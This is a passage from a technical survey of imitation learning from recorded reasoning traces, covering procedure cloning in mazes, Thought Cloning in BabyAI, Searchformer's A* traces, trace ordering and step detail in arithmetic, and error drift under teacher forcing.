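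They then shuffled the words of each explanation. This cut accuracy by 25 to 54 points when the explanation came before the answer, but by at most 3 points when it came after. A small set of key words, even in scrambled order, worked about as well as the full text. The benefit of an explanation placed after the answer therefore seems to come from learning which words go with which answers. That helps with common-sense questions, but a learner would not learn to search from scrambled search marks.

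Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation alone could explain the gain from putting an explanation first, by replacing the explanations with meaningless tokens. Accuracy rose as they added tokens, levelled off at about 11 and then fell, and it never exceeded the accuracy with real explanations. If the same holds in the maze, extra computation accounts for only part of procedure cloning's advantage.

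Later studies also mostly find that small models do better when the explanation comes after the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports this for a video-question model with about two billion parameters and 900 training examples. When the explanation came first, the model got worse and became biased towards the last option. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) trained ten models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on explanations placed after the answer, with no loss applied to the answer itself. The models' immediate answers still improved in 91% of model-test combinations. But no model exceeded 12% on problems from a hard mathematics tournament, and Sin and colleagues accept that tasks needing deep search may still require reasoning before the answer.

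Separate tasks have a less consistent record. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) repeated Hsieh and colleagues' method on medical data. On a set of biomedical questions, the method did slightly better than answers-only training at all three model sizes. On nurses' notes from a telephone health line, where the model must choose one of 12 levels of care, the result depended on model size. For the middle size, answers-only training scored 57.1 on the F1 measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the separate tasks scored 53.3 or 54.5, depending on how the experimenters chose the final version of the model.

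*Reasoning Core* (2026), which describes training language models on automatically generated puzzles, presents the most direct challenge to procedure cloning. Some of the training targets were correct step-by-step records of breadth-first search and of Dijkstra's algorithm, a related method for graphs whose links have different lengths. Training on these records consistently gave worse results than training on answers alone, even with equal training budgets and shorter traces. However, the paper measured performance on a general set of reasoning tests and on predicting ordinary web text, whereas Yang and colleagues measured whether the learner could find its way through a new maze. A trace could easily teach a learner to search mazes without improving anything else it does.

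These results suggest that the best order depends on the task. The trace should come first when the action depends on a computation too long for the learner to do in one pass. If the learner can recognise the answer in a single pass, as it often can with common-sense questions, putting the trace first mainly adds opportunities for error. A trainer can get a good idea of which case applies by training on actions alone and testing on new problems. The cloned networks failed completely on the new 32-by-32 mazes, which was a strong sign that they needed the intermediate steps.

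### What a small loss means for a long trace

Suppose a trace has five steps to predict. Given the correct earlier steps, the learner gives each correct step a probability of 0.9, and given the whole trace, it gives the correct action 0.95. The loss is

$$-5\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.95 = 0.53 + 0.05 = 0.58 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit for losses that use natural logarithms. If the learner now picks each step at random according to its own probabilities, its chance of reproducing all five is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With 100 steps at 0.99 each, the chance is only 0.37, even though the learner is ten times less likely to go wrong at any one step.

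This problem does not appear during training because of *teacher forcing*. In each term of the loss, the learner predicts a step given the expert's earlier steps, so it never has to continue from a mistake of its own. At run time it has only its own earlier steps. The cloned robot in a dead-end corridor has the same difficulty, but here it arises inside the trace, before the robot has moved. In the 100-step trace, the learner would get one step wrong on average if errors never led to more errors, and 37 if the first error made every later step wrong.

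Drift can also stop a trace from ending. Yang and colleagues' learner searches until its marks reach back to the robot. If it hits a fixed limit first, it chooses a move at random.

Still, an imperfect trace can lead to the right action. The figure of 0.59 is the chance of an exact copy, and many errors are harmless. A wrong mark in a distant corridor, for example, doesn't change the robot's first move. If q is the chance of a correct action after a flawed trace, the overall chance in the five-step example is

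$$0.59 \times 0.95 + 0.41\,q.$$

This is 0.66 if the learner can only guess among four moves (q = 0.25) and 0.89 if most errors are harmless (q = 0.8). The maze robot also starts a fresh trace after every move, so an error in one trace does not carry over into the next. But Hu and Clune's learner takes its earlier thoughts as input for each new one, so a mistaken thought can influence many later ones.

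Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, measured how often a wrong trace caused the failures of a robot arm that learns new tasks from a few demonstrations. Before each movement, their model predicts a trace of five points in the camera image that the gripper will pass through. In 20 failed attempts at each of two tasks, the trace led to the wrong object or container 40% of the time on one task and 45% on the other. In the rest, the trace was right but the arm failed to grasp, place or touch the object properly.

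The same experiments show that errors in a trace can outweigh its benefit. In simulation, the model succeeded 33% of the time when it predicted the path before moving and 54% when it skipped that step. On the real robot, predicting the path raised scores from 65% to 72% for poking objects and from 47% to 60% for moving them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the simulated training paths were too similar for the model to learn to predict them reliably, so its errors spread to the actions.

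### Training on the learner's own steps

The simplest remedy for drift is to withdraw teacher forcing gradually. Hu and Clune's learner has one part that writes a thought and another that chooses an action from it. At the start of training, the second part receives only the expert's thoughts. Their share then falls steadily to zero, so by the end the second part works only from the learner's own thoughts. At all four points in training where the two were compared, this learner did better than one with almost the same design but no training on thoughts. Hu and Clune did not test how much of the gain came from withdrawing teacher forcing.

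Hasan and colleagues ran such a test, although their model gives its answer first and explains it afterward. Early in training, the model explains the correct answer. Later, it explains its own predicted answer up to 90% of the time. On the nurses' notes, this raised the answer score from 57.3 to 59.9. On a small set of yes-or-no biomedical questions, it made almost no difference (68.1 without it and 68.0 with it).

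This remedy is flawed because the target doesn't change when the learner makes a mistake. If Hasan and colleagues' model wrongly predicts "home care", its training target is still the explanation for sending the patient to the emergency department. In the maze, if the learner's third snapshot misses a cell, the target for the fourth is still the expert's original fourth snapshot. The learner must then add the missing cell and everything the search would have reached from it in one step. In Hu and Clune's design, the fixed target teaches the learner to take the right action even after a wrong thought, which makes the learner more robust but weakens the link between thought and action. Nguyen and colleagues accept a similar trade-off by hiding a random share of the trace during training, so that the learner doesn't rely on it too heavily when choosing actions.

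Expert correction gives the learner the right target by applying DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches, to the steps of the trace. The trainer lets the learner write part of a trace, loads the result into the expert program and records the program's next step. In the example above, a program that marks every open neighbour of a marked cell would add the missing cell one round late and carry on. These recorded steps show the learner how to continue from its own mistakes. Corrections take little effort when the expert is a program, but a human expert would have to read half-finished reasoning and say what should come next. Even a program may be unable to continue from a snapshot that its search could never produce, such as one with a mark inside a wall. The trainer then needs a rule for repairing the snapshot or going back to the last valid one.

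If the expert is a language model, it can give the learner more than a single correction. In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes a trace, and the expert model gives its own probabilities for every possible next token at each point in that trace. One common form of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{learner}}}\left[\sum_{\ell} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{learner}}(\cdot \mid x_{<\ell}, s)\,\|\,p_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid x_{<\ell}, s)\big)\right].$$

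Here D_KL measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the expert's. Because x now comes from the learner, training covers the situations that the learner's own errors lead to. The method requires an expert that can continue from any partial trace, so a stored log is not enough. The expert's advice can also be poor when the learner's text is very unlike anything the expert would write.

Sin and colleagues' results suggest that it also matters whether the training text resembles the learner's own writing, and that a stronger model's explanations aren't always better for training. They trained one 24-billion-parameter model on explanations it had written itself, and separately on explanations from a stronger model. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 45.2% with its own explanations and 36.4% with the stronger model's, slightly below the 37.8% it scored without any training.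 On the other three tests, training on its own explanations gave scores less than one point higher. The model wrote all its explanations before training began and placed them after the answer, so this was not on-policy distillation.

### How much weight to give the trace

In the five-step example, the trace accounts for 0.53 of the 0.58 nats of loss and the action for 0.05. Longer traces can increase this imbalance. A network with limited capacity may therefore learn to predict the trace better and the action worse, although the trainer ultimately cares about the action. Multiplying the trace terms by a weight changes the balance. A weight of 1 keeps the loss equal to −log p(a, x | s), but trainers often use other weights.

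Hu and Clune multiply the loss on thoughts by 2, while Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss on the predicted path by 0.3. Hasan and colleagues start with all the weight on the explanation and quickly shift to 0.7 on the answer and 0.3 on the explanation. Hsieh and colleagues give no value for λ. These weights aren't directly comparable, because losses on words and distances have different scales, and a sum over many steps is larger than an average. A trainer can't reuse another project's weight without checking how both projects compute their losses.

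The weight matters most when the same network produces both the trace and the action. If separate networks produce them and training uses the expert's trace throughout, each loss affects only its own network, so changing the weight has little effect on what either learns. In the maze, the last snapshot already contains the move, so there is no separate action loss to weight.

The total loss is also an unreliable way to decide when to stop training. Hasan and colleagues repeated the separate-task method on the small set of yes-or-no questions. The version of their smallest model with the lowest validation loss scored 40.5 on the test, while the version with the best validation score for answers scored 66.0. The test had only 82 questions, and the two ways of choosing a version gave much closer results on the larger datasets. Even so, it is safer to choose both the weight and the stopping point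 by measuring how often the learner succeeds on new problems when it acts from its own traces.

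## Recording search, planning and scripted programs

Learning a program from a record of it running is a much older idea than procedure cloning. Biermann (1972), in *On the Inference of Turing Machines from Sample Computations*, studied it for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape one square at a time. A sample computation lists what the machine read and wrote at each step and which way it moved, but not its internal state. Biermann's method therefore searches for a small set of states, and rules for moving between them, that reproduces every recorded step. Far fewer machines reproduce the steps than reproduce the final answers alone.

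Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a neural network on records of this kind. The network runs small named programs that can call one another. To add 96 and 125, the program ADD calls ADD1 on the rightmost column, ADD1 writes the digit 1 and calls CARRY, and ADD then works through the remaining columns. A follow-up paper, *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017), describes each element of such a record as an input and an output. The input contains the current program, its arguments and what the network can observe, and the output contains the next program, its arguments and whether to stop.

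For sorting, Reed and de Freitas supplied 64 traces of bubble sort for each array length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all. Their network then sorted arrays of up to 60 numbers, beyond which it began to miscount its sweeps across the array. A standard sequence-to-sequence network, which maps the unsorted array straight to the sorted one, trained on the same number of examples and failed beyond length 25. On arrays of exactly 20 numbers, their network needed only eight traces for almost perfect sorting, while the standard network needed more than 250 examples. However, each trace provides more training data than one of the standard network's examples, because it contains many runs of bubble sort's subprograms and their network trained on all of them.

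The addition results are more striking, but they show that traces aren't the only way to get this kind of gain. After training on 32 examples of each length up to 20 digits, the network added 3,000-digit numbers without error. Reed and de Freitas made the task easier for the standard network by reversing the digits and lining up the two numbers, so that it could write each digit of the sum as soon as it read the matching column. With twice as many examples and no traces, it could add numbers of just over 2,000 digits. When it had to read both numbers before writing anything, it barely got past five digits. Much of the benefit of the addition trace therefore seems to come from working on one column at a time, which a trainer can sometimes arrange by reformatting the problem.

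Their learner also keeps its scratch pad when it runs. It issues commands, and ordinary code moves the pointers and writes the digits. A learner trained by procedure cloning has to produce the intermediate results itself.

### Breadth-first search, snapshot by snapshot

In the maze below, S is the robot, G is the goal, hash signs are walls and dots are open cells. The goal is two cells to the robot's right, behind a wall. The corridor above the robot is a dead end, so the only route goes down and around.

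```
. . #
S # G
. . .
```

Yang and colleagues' expert program records its search in a grid called the *visited array* and saves a copy of the grid after each round. Each marked cell holds the move that reached it (U, D, L or R).

```
round 1    round 2    round 3    round 4
U . #      U R #      U R #      U R #
S # G      S # G      S # G      S # U
D . .      D R .      D R R      D R R
```

By round 2 the search has filled the upper corridor and can go no further there. In round 4 it reaches the goal with an upward move. The program then works back along the route towards the robot, replacing the mark in each earlier cell with the move that leads towards the goal and saving another copy each time. The lower-case letters below are the replaced marks.

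```
back 1     back 2     back 3     back 4
U R #      U R #      U R #      U R #
S # U      S # U      S # U      d # U
D R u      D r u      r r u      r r u
```

The robot's cell now contains "d", so the expert's action is to move down. An implementation has to read each cell's original mark before overwriting it. Otherwise the last move of the route, here "up", gets copied all the way back to the robot.

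The trace for this decision consists of the picture of the maze and eight snapshots. The learner is a network that turns each snapshot into the next. It has five layers of 3-by-3 filters, so the new mark in a cell can depend only on cells up to five rows or columns away. This range is more than enough for a rule about neighbouring cells, but too short to find a route across a 32-by-32 maze in one pass. The same filters apply to every part of the picture, so every cell of every snapshot is an example of the same rule.

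### Results in mazes, robots and games

Yang and colleagues tested procedure cloning on four kinds of task, with a different encoding for each.

| Task | What the learner predicts before acting | Training data | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maze | Visited arrays | 5 to 40 mazes, one run in each | 10 new mazes |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Visited arrays, which give the next waypoint | 5 to 40 mazes, five runs in each | 10 new mazes |
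| Two arms sweeping particles | Coordinates of the pile's centre or a bowl | 10, 100 or 1,000 runs | New particle positions |
| Arcade-style games | A picture of the game 15 moves ahead, then the moves in reverse | 10 runs of most games | New random seeds, repeated moves, harder levels |

In the grid mazes, procedure cloning reached 100% success on new layouts, while plain cloning failed completely in the 32-by-32 ones. Data augmentation, which here added copies of the training pictures with random crops, shifts and zooms of up to 10%, helped only in the smaller mazes, as did the auxiliary task. This makes sense because training on shifted mazes can teach a network to ignore the picture's position, but not how to find a route. The percentages are coarse because there were only ten test mazes, but the gap in the larger mazes is too wide for that to explain it.

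For the four-legged robot, a breadth-first search picks each waypoint. Yang and colleagues trained one network to imitate the search, as in the grid maze, and a second to turn the waypoint and joint readings into eight joint commands. Together, the networks did better than plain cloning on new 10-by-10 and 13-by-13 mazes, while augmentation and the auxiliary task helped less. The cloned policy had to compress the whole maze into a single vector and choose joint commands from that, so some of the gain may come from separating navigation from walking. That separation requires recording the waypoints but not the search behind them.

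In the sweeping task, the score is the proportion of particles in the bowls at the end. With 1,000 demonstrations, procedure cloning scored 83.9%, and the best previous method scored 78.2%. Yang and colleagues used each method's highest test score at any point in training, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use. This especially inflates the scores of the cloned policies, because they soon overfitted.

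The expert for the games ran 500 simulations before each move. Because the branches of its search tree could be any length, the encoding starts at a fixed point 15 moves ahead and lists the moves in reverse. The move to make now therefore comes last, after everything that might help the learner choose it.

The game experiments tested the learner under conditions that its expert never faced. In one test, the game repeated the previous move 10% of the time instead of making the move the player chose. In another, which three of the five games allowed, the difficulty increased during play. Procedure cloning had the highest average score in every game under both conditions. The tree search that served as the expert did badly when moves repeated at random, unless the experimenters tuned it extensively, so the learner was more robust than its expert. The learner's scores also benefited from an extra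 design choice, which was to predict several future pictures and move lists at once.

### Is it the recorded steps or the extra computation?

Part of procedure cloning's advantage in the mazes may come from running the network many times before each move, rather than from the recorded steps. Two baselines partly test this. The auxiliary-task network, which was trained on the search marks but chose its move in a single pass, failed in the large mazes. A value iteration network, which repeats a planning calculation internally (40 times for the largest mazes) but is trained without the search marks, didn't generalise either. Yang and colleagues point out that its inventors had trained it on 5,000 mazes, with seven runs in each, so it may need more data. Making the cloned networks larger didn't help. These results suggest that the large mazes require both the steps and the repeated computation,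 at least when training on only forty mazes. A more direct test, which Yang and colleagues don't report, would be to run the same five-layer network just as many times but train it only on the final move.

The sweeping task is better evidence that the steps themselves help, because predicting one point's coordinates adds very little computation. The auxiliary-task baseline predicted the same coordinates and did worse, so letting the action depend on them seems to matter.

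Arithmetic allows a more controlled test, because a trainer can corrupt the contents of a trace while keeping its length fixed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a network of 10.6 million parameters, with no pretraining on text, to add three-digit numbers. In one version, the network wrote the digit and the carry for each column before giving the answer. They then replaced the digits, the carries or both with random ones, leaving the final answers correct. The network needed more examples than it did with correct steps, but it still eventually reached full accuracy. Correct steps therefore reduced the number of examples needed, beyond any benefit from the extra writing. When the network gave its answer with no steps, its accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, so the extra writing may have some value of its own. This agrees with what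 Wadhwa and colleagues found when they replaced explanations with meaningless tokens.

### Searchformer: a search written out as text

Unlike breadth-first search, A\* search explores the cells that look most promising first. It scores each cell it has reached as the number of moves taken to get there plus an estimate of the number remaining, and it explores the cell with the lowest score next. In mazes, the estimate is usually the distance to the goal if there were no walls.

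Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers to write out A\* searches as text. Each line of their trace has five tokens. The word "create" means that the search has added a cell to its list of candidates, and "close" means that it has explored the cell. The cell's column and row follow, then the moves made so far and the estimate of those remaining. For the small maze above, counting columns and rows from zero, the trace would begin:

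```
create 0 1 c0 c2
close  0 1 c0 c2
create 0 0 c1 c3
create 0 2 c1 c3
close  0 0 c1 c3
create 1 0 c2 c2
```

The robot's cell is zero moves from the start and, ignoring the wall, two from the goal. The cells above and below it both have a total of four, so A\* ranks them equally and goes into the dead end. If it breaks ties in order of discovery, the full search takes 14 lines, or 70 tokens. The trace ends with the plan, which lists the five cells on the route in 15 tokens. In larger mazes, the search is much longer relative to the plan.

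Lehnert and colleagues compared *search-augmented* models, which write the search and then the plan, with *solution-only* models, which write just the plan. Search-augmented models found optimal plans more often than larger solution-only models trained on ten times as many mazes. But each of their training sequences was 10 to 100 times longer, so they needed fewer mazes but no less text. The solution-only models caught up only when the training set was large, and they lost accuracy faster as the mazes grew. These comparisons were lenient because a model got 64 attempts at each maze and needed only one optimal plan.

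A stricter test required the model to reproduce the whole search exactly. The search-augmented models did this for more than 90% of new mazes, with traces thousands of tokens long. For a 2,000-token trace, that means at most about one error per 19,000 tokens. Evidently a transformer can usually get a long trace entirely right when the rules are exact and the data plentiful. Lehnert and colleagues think it also helps that a transformer can look back at every earlier step.

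The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives the percentage of 200 new puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45 million | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| Search-augmented | 45 million | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5 | 93.7 |
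| Solution-only | 175 million | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| Search-augmented | 175 million | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| Solution-only | about 750 million | 96.5 | 92.2 |

The standard errors are mostly around one point. Training on the search made plans more likely to be optimal, but at 175 million parameters it no longer increased the share of puzzles solved. Some traces came close to 100,000 tokens, and Lehnert and colleagues dropped those over 10,000 to fit the rest into memory. That probably removed many of the hardest puzzles.

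*Searchformer* is the original search-augmented model after further training to shorten its searches. The original model had learned from a version of A\* that breaks ties at random, so it could write many different searches for the same puzzle. For each training puzzle, the experimenters sampled 32 attempts and took the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan. If this search was shorter than the one in the training data, they replaced the old one with it. They then trained the model further on the new set, and ran the whole process three times. On puzzles it solved optimally, the final model's searches were 26.8% shorter on average than those of A\*.

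The learner is no longer imitating its expert at this point. The first training stage taught it a procedure that worked, and the later stages rewarded it for departing from that procedure. This is useful if the aim is to solve puzzles with less computation, but the traces no longer record how A\* would have solved them. This version of A\* is also a fairly easy benchmark to beat, because it estimates the remaining work in Sokoban only by summing the distance from each box to its nearest target.

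Lehnert and colleagues distinguish their method from procedure cloning by saying that theirs also teaches failed attempts. This distinction holds for the encoding that Yang and colleagues used for games, which keeps only the best line of play, but not for their maze snapshots, which include every dead end the search entered.

### Choosing the search and what to write down

A single maze can have many correct traces. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes training data with five traces for each of 7.2 million mazes. They come from breadth-first search, depth-first search (which follows one corridor to its end before backing up), A\*, a search from both ends at once, and dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks off cells that lead nowhere. In the small maze above, breadth-first search marks six cells before it turns back, while dead-end filling blocks two cells and leaves only the route.

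A shorter trace isn't necessarily easier to learn, because each step may depend on information that is harder to find. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports training the same small transformer separately on 50,000 breadth-first and 50,000 depth-first traces of 20-node trees. The model took much longer to learn the depth-first traces. In breadth-first search, it can tell from the latest token whether any nodes are left to visit. In depth-first search, it has to check whether it has visited every child of the current node, using information scattered along the trace.

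The trace may also omit information needed for the next step. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, trained transformers on traces of several search algorithms. Some choose directly among all the nodes they could visit next. Others, such as Monte Carlo tree search, start at the root and choose a branch at each level until they reach an unvisited node. The traces recorded only the node each algorithm ended up visiting. The trained models found rewards about as well as the algorithms they imitated, but their probabilities for each next step matched those of the direct algorithms closely and those of the branch-by-branch algorithms much less well.

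Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing record of the branches, without which the model has to make the whole descent in a single prediction. They attribute the rest to randomness in the algorithms, where the order of some visits hardly affects the outcome. In either case, a learner that scores as well as its expert may not have learned the expert's procedure.

Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, found a similar gap in Searchformer's format when they adapted it to logical proofs. A "create" line gives the new cell but not the cell it came from. In a maze, the coordinates and costs usually make the earlier cell easy to work out, but a conclusion in a proof may follow from several earlier statements, and a reader can't check it without knowing which. Opedal and colleagues therefore recorded the premises and the rule used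 at every step. They trained small Llama models on these traces and then with reinforcement learning. On one set of proofs, a three-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct proofs to 93.5% at best. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which had examples in its prompt but no such training, reached 79.6%.

They also varied how well A\* estimated the remaining work. On the set with fewer possible steps, models learned best from searches with perfect estimates. On another set with many more possible steps, models were more accurate on new problems after training on searches with imperfect estimates. This may be because a search with perfect estimates makes few wrong turns, so its traces contain few examples of recovering from one.

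Some developers now deliberately include failed attempts in training data. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses a modified A\* search to write traces for Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Ordinary solutions list only the operations that worked, while these traces also show failed attempts followed by a step that returns to an earlier position. The search need not find the shortest solution, because its purpose is to produce informative examples.

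But wrong turns make traces longer, and the learner gains little from many of them. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a way to remove some before recording. At each position in a board puzzle, ordinary A\* adds every legal move to its list, while the modified version adds only the two to which a trained model gives the highest probability. It still finds optimal plans, and its traces are about 36% shorter. Searchformer shortens searches by training the learner further after it has imitated the expert. This method changes the expert first, so the learner never trains on the longer traces.

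A trainer who only needs good decisions could also run a real search alongside the learner. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on records of searches through linked academic papers, and its success rate rose from 0.262 to 0.500. When an external search algorithm chose where the fine-tuned model should look next, the rate was 0.548. That difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty, so in this case the model had learned to search without most of the algorithm's help.

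### How much detail each step needs

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a trainer describes the same addition procedure in more or less detail. They compared four ways of writing a sum such as 128 + 367. The plain format gives the answer, 495. The reversed format gives the answer with the units digit first, as 594. The simplified trace writes the digit and carry for each column and then the answer. The detailed trace also lists the digits still to be added, the sum for the current column and the partial result.

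| Format | Tokens per example | Examples needed for 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | Not reached with 10,000 |
| Reversed | 15 | More than 4,000 |
| Simplified trace | 64 | 2,000 |
| Detailed trace | 281 | 1,000 |

Each increase in detail reduced the number of examples needed, although a detailed example is more than 20 times as long as a plain one. Reversing the answer, which adds no reasoning, gave the largest improvement relative to example length. A network can write the 5 in 495 from the 8 and the 7 alone, whereas to write the 4 first it has to know whether the other columns produce a carry. This matches what Reed and de Freitas saw when they lined up the columns for their standard network.

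Detail helps only if the steps are easy. Lee and colleagues tried two detailed traces for subtraction. One works through the columns from right to left and corrects the result at the end if it should be negative. The other first checks which number is larger and swaps them if necessary, which is closer to what people learn at school. The network did much worse with the second trace, and most of its errors came from the opening comparison, a hard step that it had to get right before starting the subtraction. It handled the remaining steps correctly. Traces for sines and square roots brought little improvement, probably because their steps involve powers and divisions that are about as hard as the original problem.

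A model that has already trained on ordinary text may also do worse with a trace than without one. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 1,000 subtraction problems in each format. It scored 84.8% with plain answers, 66.0% with reversed answers, 15.4% with the simplified trace and 99.5% with the detailed one. The researchers suggest that the model first had to unlearn its usual way of writing subtraction. If so, a terse, unfamiliar notation may hurt more than it helps, while a detailed trace provides enough information to overcome the problem. A trainer who tried only the simplified trace could easily have concluded that recording the steps was a mistake.

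With all of these formats, the small networks added numbers accurately at the lengths in their training data but struggled with longer ones, even though the procedure for each column is the same. Reed and de Freitas's network read only the digits under its pointers, so a column in a 3,000-digit sum looked the same as one in a 20-digit sum.

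## Recording the verbal reasoning of people and language models

Traces in ordinary language avoid the unfamiliar notation that seems to have troubled GPT-3, and most human experts can't report their thinking in any other form. But unlike a search log, a written explanation can skip steps, and a trainer can't run it to check that it leads to the recorded action.

### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune tested verbal reasoning in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each mission is a written instruction that may combine several tasks, such as putting a key beside a blue ball and then picking up a green key. The objects are often behind closed or locked doors, so a mission can take hundreds of moves.

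Their learner has two networks. At each step, the *thought generator* reads the mission, the views so far and its own earlier thoughts, and writes a short sentence. The *action generator* reads the mission, the views and the new sentence, and chooses a move. With m for the mission, o for a view, h for a thought and a for an action, the loss for a run of T steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-2\log p(h_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, h_{<t})\;-\;\log p(a_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, h_t)\Big].$$

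The first term trains the thought generator and the second trains the action generator. Apart from the weight of 2, this is the procedure cloning loss with a one-sentence trace before every action.

The paper's subtitle refers to "Imitating Human Thinking", but all of the thoughts are a scripted solver's internal states put into English. In one run, the thought is "explore unseen area" for six steps and then "open green door to explore" for two. Each thought names the current subgoal and often its purpose, which distinguishes opening a door to complete a task from opening it to look inside, but none includes a comparison between doors.

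The training set contained a million runs, with noise added to imitate online commentary. Each step had a 1% chance of being interrupted by a random thought and one to six random actions, so a run of average length had roughly one interruption. Real commentary is messier, because speakers also fall silent, describe things late or talk about something else for minutes at a time.

The table shows how often each learner completed new missions of the same kind.

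| Learner | Parameters (millions) | Training runs (millions) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | 1 | 91.2 |
| Behavioural cloning, more data | 20.6 | 2 | 91.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 | 1 | 91.9 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network and more data | 83.9 | 2 | 92.7 |
| Thought Cloning's design, no loss on thoughts | 82.5 | 1 | 65.5 |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 | 1 | 96.2 |

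The comparison with the learner that has the same design but no training on thoughts shows the most striking gap but is the least informative, because that learner did far worse than plain cloning. Its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points, so the design is probably hard to train from actions alone. The best cloned policy is a fairer comparison. It had a slightly larger network and twice as many runs, but still failed on 7.3% of missions, about twice as often as Thought Cloning.

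Adding language doesn't always improve performance, though. Hu and Clune cite a similar system, *Think Before You Act*, that also trained on a million BabyAI runs with text. It succeeded 85.2% of the time, less often than plain cloning, even though its network was larger than any Hu and Clune used.

Plain cloning also took orders of magnitude longer to reach the level that Thought Cloning reached early in training. This compares training time, not the number of demonstrations needed, and the learners used different settings, with a peak learning rate ten times as high for Thought Cloning. The higher rate alone can't explain the speed, because the control without a loss on thoughts used the same rate and did worst of all. Better-tuned plain cloning might still have narrowed the gap.

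Hu and Clune then tried harder missions. They measured difficulty by the length of the solver's solution and by a score from 1 to 9 that counts the tasks in a mission and the constraints on their order. Training missions averaged 84 moves and a score of 2.7. Missions with more than 175 moves or a score of at least 4 counted as outside the training distribution. This definition is loose, because a score of 4 is less than one standard deviation above the average. The hardest missions, which needed more than 425 moves, made up fewer than 6 in 100,000 randomly generated missions, so a million training runs would have included fewer than about 60 of them. Thought Cloning beat plain cloning at every level of difficulty, and its lead grew as the missions got harder. It also adapted better when both learners trained further on the harder missions, except at a score of 4, where both were almost perfect.

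In another test, the action generator received the solver's thoughts instead of the learner's own and performed almost perfectly, even on the hardest missions. Its moves therefore depend on the thoughts, and most of the remaining failures come from errors in the thoughts, not in how the action generator follows them.

Early versions of the learner had trouble recovering from a bad thought. One version trained only on the solver's thoughts. In one test, it started trying to pick up a blue box at step 53 and was still trying when the run ended at step 2,880. Another version switched abruptly to its own thoughts partway through training and began to write nonsense such as "pickup door door". Gradually withdrawing the solver's thoughts fixed both problems, although Hu and Clune give no success rates for the earlier versions.

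### Explanations as a training signal

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) also used explanations generated by a program rather than a person. Agents learned from rewards in a room with four objects, where they had to choose the odd one out, such as the only green object. Before each choice, the program described the object in front of the agent. After the choice, it explained why the choice was right or wrong. The agents learned to predict these sentences as an auxiliary task. In a three-dimensional version of the room, agents trained with explanations solved more than 90% of the tasks, while agents trained without them stayed near chance.

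One of their experiments tests whether explanations can resolve an ambiguity in the training data. During training, the correct object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture, so a rule based on any of the three earned the same reward. In the test, a different object stood out on each feature. Agents without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents whose explanations mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards did not favour it. The training data for the driving network that braked in response to a dashboard light had the same kind of ambiguity, and a comment about the pedestrian might have helped resolve it.

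The explanations helped most when they described what the agent was doing. Sentences about other objects in the room helped much less, and sentences taken from other rooms didn't help at all. This matters for narrated recordings because people often talk about something other than what they are doing. The agents also started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences, which a program can produce much more easily than a person can.

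Evidence from real people is more limited and more mixed. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Guan and colleagues in which people marked the relevant parts of video-game images. The experimenters varied everything else in the images, and the learners improved. Lampinen and colleagues also cite Hase and Bansal, who found no benefit from training models to produce explanations for language tasks.

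A 2019 study by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues comes closer to Thought Cloning with human experts. The study recorded pairs of people playing a strategy game, with one player writing instructions and the other carrying them out. A learner that wrote an instruction before acting did better than one that copied the actions directly. The human instructions are process information, because the second player's moves depended on them. But the first player wrote them for someone else to follow, and may have left out most of the thinking behind them.

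Collecting verbal reasoning from narrated video is still mostly a proposal. Hu and Clune point to MineCLIP, a project that cleaned up the captions of Minecraft videos well enough to train a model on them. That model learned to match text with video, which is much easier than learning to think before acting, because a caption can match a scene without having influenced the player's actions.

### Recording people as they think aloud

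Software now does much of the work of transcribing speech. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people talking while they played the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which players combine numbers to make 24, and used language tools to transcribe and annotate the recordings. Newell and Simon's study had only seven people talking aloud. Wurgaft and colleagues were studying how people reason, so they did not train a policy on the recordings. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes a smaller collection, from 18 people, which the researchers used only to develop prompts for annotating reasoning.

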